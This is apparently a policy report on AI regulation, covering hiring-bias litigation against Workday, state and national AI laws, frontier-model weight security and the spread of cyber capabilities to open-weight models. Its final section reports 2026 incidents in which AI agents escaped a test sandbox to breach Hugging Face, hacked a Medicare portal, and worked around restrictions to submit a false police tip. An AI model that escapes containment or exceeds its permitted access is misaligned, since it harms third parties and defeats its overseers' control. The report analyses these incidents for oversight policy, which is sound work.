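The court had to decide how a law written for employers could apply to a supplier. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday was not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But Workday could plausibly be the employers' "agent" if they had handed its software their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

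On 22 June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, went further under California law. She ruled that a supplier acting as an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, even if its customer is not, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). The law can also protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

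These rulings could solve much of the problem of reach, since a supplier can change a tool for all its customers at once. They would probably not extend to a company such as OpenAI if Workday built a tool on its model, because employers delegate applicant screening to Workday, not to the model's developer.

The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2025 Lin let people over 40 join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the group bringing the age claim, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the court filings. The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

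Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. Its customers choose whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them. The company also points out that applicants describe the same rejection or silence from both the 112 employers that had switched on a feature and nearly 500 that hadn't.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds. According to figures the plaintiffs cite, employers using Workday made about 27 million job offers for 356 million applications in 2024, or one offer for every 13 applications. Most applicants would hear nothing or be rejected by either group of employers, even if the software had made one group's odds much worse. Comparing success rates by age or race would be more useful.

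Workday's better argument is that nobody has produced such a comparison for age. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over did not include it. Workday has run bias tests, but Lin ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the results, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. So the law may well cover the harm and apply to the supplier, but the applicants may still lose because they can't get the evidence.

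### Washington stops pursuing disparate impact

Unlike a rejected applicant, a public agency such as the EEOC can demand an employer's records and compare thousands of decisions without waiting for years of litigation. But in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That September the Associated Press reported on an internal memo instructing EEOC staff to close the remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of the month.

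Other agencies followed. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The order did not repeal the law on hiring. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main job discrimination statute in 1991, and people can still sue. The change may also have cost applicants fewer AI cases than it seems. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that even before the order, the EEOC had not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI. It had only filed a brief in support of Mobley. (iTutorGroup's software used a simple age limit.)

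Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for an agency, and they depend on unsettled legal questions. Two federal appeals courts have ruled that only employees, not job applicants, can claim disparate impact under the age discrimination statute. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal on that point before the case ends. If a higher court later sides with Workday, the largest group in the case could lose its claim.

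An administration can't easily argue both that existing law makes new AI rules unnecessary and that its agencies should stop using the part of that law best suited to AI, the protection against unintended discrimination. Americans still have that protection, but for now it depends mostly on private lawyers and the states.

### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool beforehand. The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the four-fifths example, by sex, race and ethnicity. The audit need not cover age or disability, which are the basis of two of the main claims against Workday.

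An employer doesn't have to pass the audit. If the auditor finds a ratio of 0.67, the employer can publish it and keep using the tool. The city also defined the tools narrowly, so an employer is covered only if it relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets that description.

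For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some don't use automated hiring tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. The researchers chose their title because an outsider can't distinguish these cases from violations.

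The employers had good reason not to publish their ratios. An employer that published a ratio of 0.67 would give rejected applicants their first piece of evidence, while the fine for publishing nothing is small. It is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the total could grow, but only if the city detected the violations.

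A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, concluded that New York City's enforcement of its law on hiring tools had been "ineffective". In the first two years, which the audit covered, the city's consumer department received only two complaints. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, three-quarters of their calls were misdirected. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department has promised to carry out most of the recommendations.

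New York defined the tools its law covered in a way that let employers avoid it, and the regulator waited for complaints even though applicants often didn't know that software had rejected them. The law's failure therefore doesn't prove that audits are useless. A law could instead require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool, so that inspectors could at least tell exempt companies from those breaking the law.

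### Colorado, California and other states

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went furthest on paper. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination by an AI system. It would also have required them to assess their systems' effects in advance and report to the state's attorney general. Lawmakers moved the start date from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on amendments, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026).

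xAI sued on 9 April. It argued that the law violated free speech by making developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reported. Two weeks later the federal government joined xAI's side, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

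The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated the constitutional right to equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparate impact. A company that fears liability for unequal results might adjust scores by race to make the results equal, and that would be intentional discrimination. Colorado also exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department considered a licence to discriminate.

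The concern about adjusted scores is serious, and the loan example shows how the pressure to adjust them could arise. But a company can often reduce a gap without looking at anyone's race, for instance by dropping a criterion that doesn't predict job performance. The argument would also be hard to limit to AI, because federal hiring law creates the same pressure for every employer.

No court has decided the question. On 27 April, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in xAI's case, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that enforcement of the state's 2024 law was on hold. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a July federal proposal against state AI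 laws still named Colorado's ban.

Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops the assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, the new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), instead requires a company to tell people when software will materially influence a decision about matters such as a job, a loan or a home. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. They can correct wrong data and ask for a review by a person with the authority to change the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

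The reviewer must not simply accept the software's answer, and this may be hard to ensure. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI. When the AI was heavily biased towards one race, people followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

The new law is stronger on liability. A court hearing a discrimination claim must divide the fault between developer and deployer. The law also cancels contract terms that would shield either company from paying for its own share. This limits developers' ability to pass liability to their customers, a practice British parliamentarians criticised. But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can largely avoid these duties by not marketing it for such decisions and by forbidding that use in its terms. An employer that ranks applicants with the chatbot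 anyway will then normally bear the blame alone.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, based on an estimated need for 0.4 of a full-time job. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wants at least a year's delay instead, because such a statement doesn't bind the department. The privacy group EPIC has asked for stronger rules. The detailed rules were still a draft in late October. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*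 (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law again.

California has made more use of its existing laws. In October 2025 its Civil Rights Council confirmed in new regulations that the state's job discrimination law covers automated systems. Employers must keep the data from those systems for four years, so the evidence is more likely to still exist when a rejected applicant looks for it. A court may also consider whether the employer tested for bias. Separate privacy rules apply from January 2027 to companies that let software replace human judgement in important decisions.

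| Rule | What the company must do | What a rejected applicant gains | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, since July 2023 | Commission an audit, publish a summary and notify candidates | Information about the data used, on request | City consumer department |
| California job rules, since October 2025 | Keep data for four years | Better access to evidence for a claim | State civil rights department and private lawsuits |
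| Illinois, since January 2026 | Avoid AI that has a discriminatory effect, and give notice | A claim based on that effect | State human rights department and private lawsuits |
| Connecticut, since October 2026 | Give notice, from October 2027 | The employer can't use the AI's role as a defence | State human rights commission, for discrimination claims |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Assess risks, give notice, and offer an opt-out or a human appeal | Information about how the software was used | State privacy agency and attorney general |
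| Colorado, from January 2027 | Give notice and keep records for three years | An explanation, correction of data and human review | Attorney general only |

None of these rules requires a tool to pass a fairness test before an employer uses it. The European Union's rules for high-risk systems come closer, but lawmakers have delayed them.

### Britain and Australia rely on complaints

British law has a close equivalent of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer or lender whose rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage has to show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. No government has told the regulator to stop using this part of the law, so on paper British applicants are now better protected than Americans.

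Somebody usually has to bring a claim for discrimination law to be enforced. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to his work in 2021 after the company's software repeatedly failed to recognise his face. The equality regulator and a union paid for his case. Uber settled in 2024 without a ruling on whether the software was biased, so the case set no precedent for other couriers.

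Even a ruling might not have helped them much. Since 2015, employment tribunals in discrimination cases have had no power to recommend changes for an employer's wider workforce, so a tribunal can award compensation to the person who sued and the employer can keep using the tool. Britain also has no close equivalent of the class action that Mobley wants to bring.

Public bodies have a stricter duty, because they must consider the effect on equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The court didn't accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. Parliament could put a similar duty on large private employers without passing a law about AI, although someone would still have to check that they complied.

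In Australia, a person who suspects discrimination under federal law first complains to the Australian Human Rights Commission. The commission tries to settle the dispute but can't decide who is right, so if the talks fail, the applicant normally has to go to a federal court. Since December 2022, employers have also had a positive duty to take reasonable steps to eliminate sex discrimination at work, and since December 2023 the commission has been able to investigate and issue compliance notices without a complaint. Federal law creates no matching duty for race, age or disability.

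In the four-fifths example, the employer rejected 60 of the 100 women who applied. It would have rejected only 40 if it had selected women at the same rate as men. Each of the 60 knows she didn't get the job, but she can't tell whether she was one of the 20 who would otherwise have been selected.

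## Who sets security standards for frontier models?

In practice, developers set most of the security rules for frontier models themselves. These rules have to work before anything goes wrong, because a court can't retrieve a stolen copy of a model, although it can compensate a job applicant whom a biased tool rejected.

Governments have two separate security problems: protecting frontier models from thieves and saboteurs, and protecting everyone else from what the models can do to computer systems. A developer could guard its model's weights perfectly and still sell access to a customer who uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

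### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

A model's weights are computer files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals untouched. SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024 that the owner may never notice. An intruder could also alter the weights so that the model misbehaves for the developer's customers.

Developers normally block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close offenders' accounts. These safeguards depend on requests passing through computers the developer controls. Someone with a stolen copy of the model can run it elsewhere without filters or logs, and can share more copies.

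The thief also avoids nearly all the cost of building the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), so $1,000 bought at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words.

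RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights had leaked irreversibly. It cited reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. If the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte a second, a full copy would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic described limits of this kind in 2025. Developers can't disconnect these computers from the outside world entirely, because customers need to reach the model at any hour.

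### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier companies and in government. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting faulty software to bribing employees. It then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough limit on the attacker's budget and time |
|---|---|---|
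| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for opportunities | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider | $1 million and several months |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | $10 million and a year |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable state agencies | $1 billion and several years |

Level 5 is far beyond normal commercial practice. RAND noted an official US assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate American critical infrastructure, so even a company that met the requirements for a power station might lose its weights to a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft of detailed requirements for level 5, describes attackers with expertise years ahead of anything public. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a national programme, covering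 hardware, staff and buildings as well as software, to reach level 5.

Developers have said more about which attackers they aim to stop than about how well their defences would work. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that single out the company. That target is a little short of RAND's level 3, which includes insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended a RAND level for each dangerous capability, from about level 2 for serious help with cyberattacks to level 4 for automating AI research. Outsiders can learn from these recommendations what security Google thinks a model will need, but not which level the company has reached.

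The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. The speaker acknowledged that no company had said so publicly. In a later report on protecting the research ideas behind models, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. If these estimates are right, a determined state agency could probably steal the weights of most frontier models.

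*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine a company's defences in confidence and publish only a conclusion. It also recommends that they check information security alongside misuse and unintended behaviour, and rely less on what the company tells them. However, Brundage and colleagues don't think it is feasible yet for an audit to rule out serious deception by the company.

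### Codes and standards

The British government published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal and include training staff, protecting models and data, testing, and monitoring. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification that April and later into a full European standard, EN 304 223.

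Both the code and the standard are voluntary, but a hospital could bind a supplier to the standard by contract. The same baseline is meant to suit both frontier developers and a small company's chatbot. A developer could follow all 13 principles and still be unable to stop the attackers in RAND's top two levels.

In the United States, NIST published secure development practices for generative AI in 2024. In December 2025, it released a preliminary draft that applied its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Both are voluntary for private companies. Federal agencies must follow NIST's security controls for their own systems, so a developer that wants to sell to them may have to meet some of those controls.

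In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised Britain's AISI a "significant role" in shaping international understanding of technical standards, and said the government would publish its first list of priorities the same afternoon. AISI's expertise should improve the standards, but somebody would still have to make them compulsory. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to protect them, and Australia's November proposal would do the same.

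Developers have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, which is an argument for leaving security standards to them, but they have much less reason to pay for the protection the public needs. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business and everyone else $9 billion in damage. A security programme that cuts the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points is worth $50 million a year to the developer and $500 million to society as a whole. If the programme costs $200 million a year, a developer that considers only its own losses will not buy it.

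### Anthropic decides who gets Claude Mythos Preview

Protecting a model's weights does not protect other people's computers from the model. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

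Outside evidence is important because a developer may gain publicity by calling its product dangerous. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. He found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. The difference matters because a defender mainly needs to find and repair a flaw, while an attacker also has to turn it into a working attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* supports the view that the jump was real, counting Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest advances in hacking ability since AISI began testing in 2023.

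Giving defenders a head start can be worthwhile. Narayan (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that frontier AI helped find and address 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of code across 18 departments in two British government pilots. He did not say how serious the weaknesses were or how many a conventional review would have caught.

But no law required Anthropic to hold the model back. The company judged the danger too great, chose most of the organisations that would get protection first, and could have ended the restriction at any time. The choice of partners had public consequences, since some banks could repair their systems while the Federal Reserve was still waiting for the model. OpenAI was also free to release GPT-5.5 on different terms.

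On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Again, the company judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough. Three days later the Commerce Department overruled it and used export controls to cut off foreign users.

### How long before an open model can do the same?

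Restricting a closed model helps only until somebody publishes the weights of a model that is equally good at hacking. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models were already too close to closed ones for the restriction to matter much. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

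*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, which Lee and Barry (2026) wrote for Epoch AI in October, bases its estimate on an index of cyber capability. The best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Its testers gave models 70 short tasks and also tested them on simulated company networks. To measure the gap, they found an older closed model that had done about as well and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because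 it comes from fewer tests.

The two estimates overlap and come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap grew between July and October. They also describe an average model release better than a sudden jump. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

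If the lag of six to seven months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it in October or November 2026. That would give defenders half a year to find weaknesses, write fixes and persuade everyone to install them. Attackers are also getting faster at exploiting weaknesses before fixes reach users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on a popular web browser for about $1,000 each before users received the security update.

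A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient data to the developer, and researchers can study how the model works. But a closed model's safeguards mostly disappear when anyone can run and alter the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Even when a model is trained to refuse such tasks, people with the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to AISI.

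An open-weight developer therefore has to act before it publishes the weights. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in late October. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) described the company's account of measuring and reducing the model's hacking ability as frank and unusual for a product launch. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

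Removing the material is better than teaching the model to refuse, because it leaves no hidden skill for someone to unlock. But the removal reversed only about a sixth of the model's gain over its predecessor (9.5 of 57.5 points). The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but if each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, an attacker who tried twice would succeed at least once 96% of the time.

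Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi had matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

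The simulated networks had no human defenders, and neither model completed the hardest one, so AISI warned that the results don't show that either could break into a well-defended network. But less than six months after the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, anyone could download a model that performed about as well in these tests. Moonshot voluntarily chose both to remove the material and to publish the weights.

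### What infrastructure law adds

Dangerous capabilities are likely to spread, so the harm they cause will depend heavily on how well the targets defend themselves. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure could come within two years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find.

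*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October that strained the specialists who respond to them. Lambert thinks the strain may mean the system is working, because people are finding and repairing flaws. That is plausible for organisations with good security teams, but others may leave a known flaw unrepaired for months unless somebody makes them fix it.

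The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update Britain's 2018 security rules for services such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. It would also extend them to large data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. The government introduced the Bill in November 2025, and it was still in the House of Lords in October 2026. These organisations would have to take suitable security measures and send a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours. The highest fines would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

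As introduced, the Bill mainly binds operators and their suppliers. It applies to a model developer only if the developer also runs a covered service, such as a large data centre, or if a regulator designates it as a critical supplier. Its duties would then concern the security of that service. Suppose an attacker uses a model to shut down a water company's pumps. The regulator could fine the water company for poor defences, but the Bill gives it no power over the developer for releasing a model that made the attack easy.

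Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK gov floats new essential services measures* that ministers considered a ban on buying from risky vendors in August 2026. A ban could put commercial pressure on a developer that wants to sell to hospitals or energy companies, but it would have no effect on an attacker who has downloaded an open model.

The government went further on 12 October, when Narayan told MPs that the country could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. He said ministers were considering how the Bill could deal with loss of control as well as hacking, and how organisations could report near misses. This was a considerable change from February, when he had seen no reason to give AISI statutory powers.

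A week later the government tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

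If Smith is right, the clause would bind developers directly and could give Britain the legal right of access that AISI lacks. But the government still has to consult industry and write the detailed rules in secondary legislation. Those rules will determine whether officials can test a model before release or only investigate after an incident. An investigation could prevent another attack of the same kind but would do little for the first victim.

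MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee are also examining the plans, and will compare the Bill's proposed protections with evidence from developers and former employees (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said on 14 October that senior officials had admitted the government had not decided "how or when it will act". The amendment came five days later, but it does not by itself settle what a developer will have to do.

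Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act also puts its duties mainly on the owners and operators of important services. In the United States, the June 2026 executive order directed the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding security directives to civilian federal agencies. For private operators, it set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to co-ordinate how software flaws are found and fixes distributed. Companies take part voluntarily (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

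Sharing repairs in this way could help a small hospital more than another legal duty would. The hospital can install an update, but it usually can't repair a flaw in software it bought from a supplier. Until the supplier does, the hospital may have to choose between running the faulty system and switching it off.

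## Would mandatory testing have prevented the incidents of 2026?

A law that required only a test before public release would probably not have prevented the incidents. In June and July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into or misused other organisations' computer systems. In the three cases below, the companies were running the models themselves, in tests or internal work, and no customer was involved.

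### What happened

The attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face resulted from a July test in which OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it used only internally. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the models ran as agents in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. The company had turned off some safeguards for the test.

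The agents began communicating through Artifactory, a program that stores software components. City & State PA (2026) reports that they then used a previously unknown flaw in it to leave the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI attributes this to the models' attempts to solve the test.

California alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, according to the summary of its complaint in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI reports that it detected unexpected behaviour and investigated. But California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only days afterwards, from Hugging Face.

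The Australian breach happened earlier but became known later. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs it from documents a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

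Anthropic's case did the least damage. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

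| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | 19 June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Stage | Evaluation, mainly of an internal research model | Internal research task | Evaluation or internal use of a model already on sale |
| Harm | Break-in to a production database | Access to non-public data and program files | One false tip |
| Who found it | Hugging Face told OpenAI | OpenAI, in a later review | Anthropic |
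| Wait before the affected party was told | None, because it noticed first | 83 days | About two months |

According to the complaint, OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The earlier targets included RubyGems, a library of shared code, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

### What each duty would have changed

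Entries marked with an asterisk are judgements about what would have happened. The others follow from the dates, the stage of the incident or the public record.

| Duty | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before public release | No change for the research model, which was internal-only | Little or no change, because the agent was internal* | Little change, because Anthropic had already released the model* |
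| Control of internal use | Probably prevented* | Probably prevented* | Possibly prevented, by limits on internet access* |
| Reporting by a deadline | Prevented only if near misses counted and somebody acted on the report* | Not prevented, but Services Australia could have heard about four weeks sooner* | Not prevented, but a shorter wait* |
| Existing computer-misuse or privacy law | Not prevented; two lawsuits followed | Not prevented; Australia is considering changes to its criminal law | Not prevented; a claim looks difficult without intent* |

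A requirement to test models before release does not by itself cover harm a model causes during testing or internal use, so it would not yet have applied to the research model, which had not reached the public. Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since October 2025, about nine months before the false tip. A tester could have caught that behaviour beforehand only by giving the model realistic websites and watching what it did when a task became difficult.

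Mandatory testing could even cause more incidents of this kind. The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, the ability governments most want tested. In the same month, models that AISI was testing also attacked real targets. A law that requires such tests should therefore also require testers to contain the models.

Release tests might still have helped indirectly, because models from the same company often share training methods and a bad result for one can be a warning about the next. But OpenAI already had a warning from its own sandbox and did not act on it in time.

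### Controlling models inside the company

The agents started using Artifactory to communicate in May, and in early July they compromised the program and caused an outage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. If the law had required OpenAI to stop a test whenever a model left its sandbox, the July attack would probably not have happened.

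Better monitoring might also have been enough. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company has an interest in praising those guardrails, but the finding also reflects badly on it, because it had suitable monitoring and left it off for some of its most capable models. Blocking the models' answers would have spoiled the test by hiding what they could do, but monitoring that only alerted staff would not have changed the scores.

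The agent in the Medicare case also lacked a public model's usual safeguards, although its task was to research medical spending and OpenAI had not asked it to hack anything. A rule barring such agents from the live internet without close supervision would probably have prevented the breach.

Since the incidents, OpenAI has promised stronger network protections and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A model without internet access is less useful for research, and a test on simulated websites is less realistic. But the companies took these steps soon after the incidents became public, so the drawbacks were evidently tolerable.

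Writing such controls into law is harder because many product rules apply only when a company offers something to customers. Constantin points out that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, although OpenAI says the research model was internal-only. A court might have to decide whether a model that gets out by itself has been released.

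The term "internal deployment" could also leave a gap. A lawyer could argue that a company evaluating a model has not yet deployed it, and the Hugging Face attack would then fall outside the rule. A safer rule would cover every run in which a highly capable model can use tools or might reach a network, including training and evaluation.

OpenAI's review, which found the Medicare breach, covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", too many for officials to watch themselves. A regulator could instead inspect how the company monitors its models, who can stop a run and whether staff investigate alarms. A foreign regulator would have less power to do this, since the computers may be in the United States. Its main means of pressure would be to make inspection a condition of selling in its market.

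### Reporting deadlines and the missing 54 days

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. If the law had required OpenAI to notify the agency within three days of 12 August, the agency would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. Most of the delay would have remained, because for most of those 57 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

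Lawmakers could count the reporting deadline from the date a company should have discovered an incident, which would give it a reason to check its records sooner. Lawmakers would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable, so a reporting rule would still depend on a standard for internal controls.

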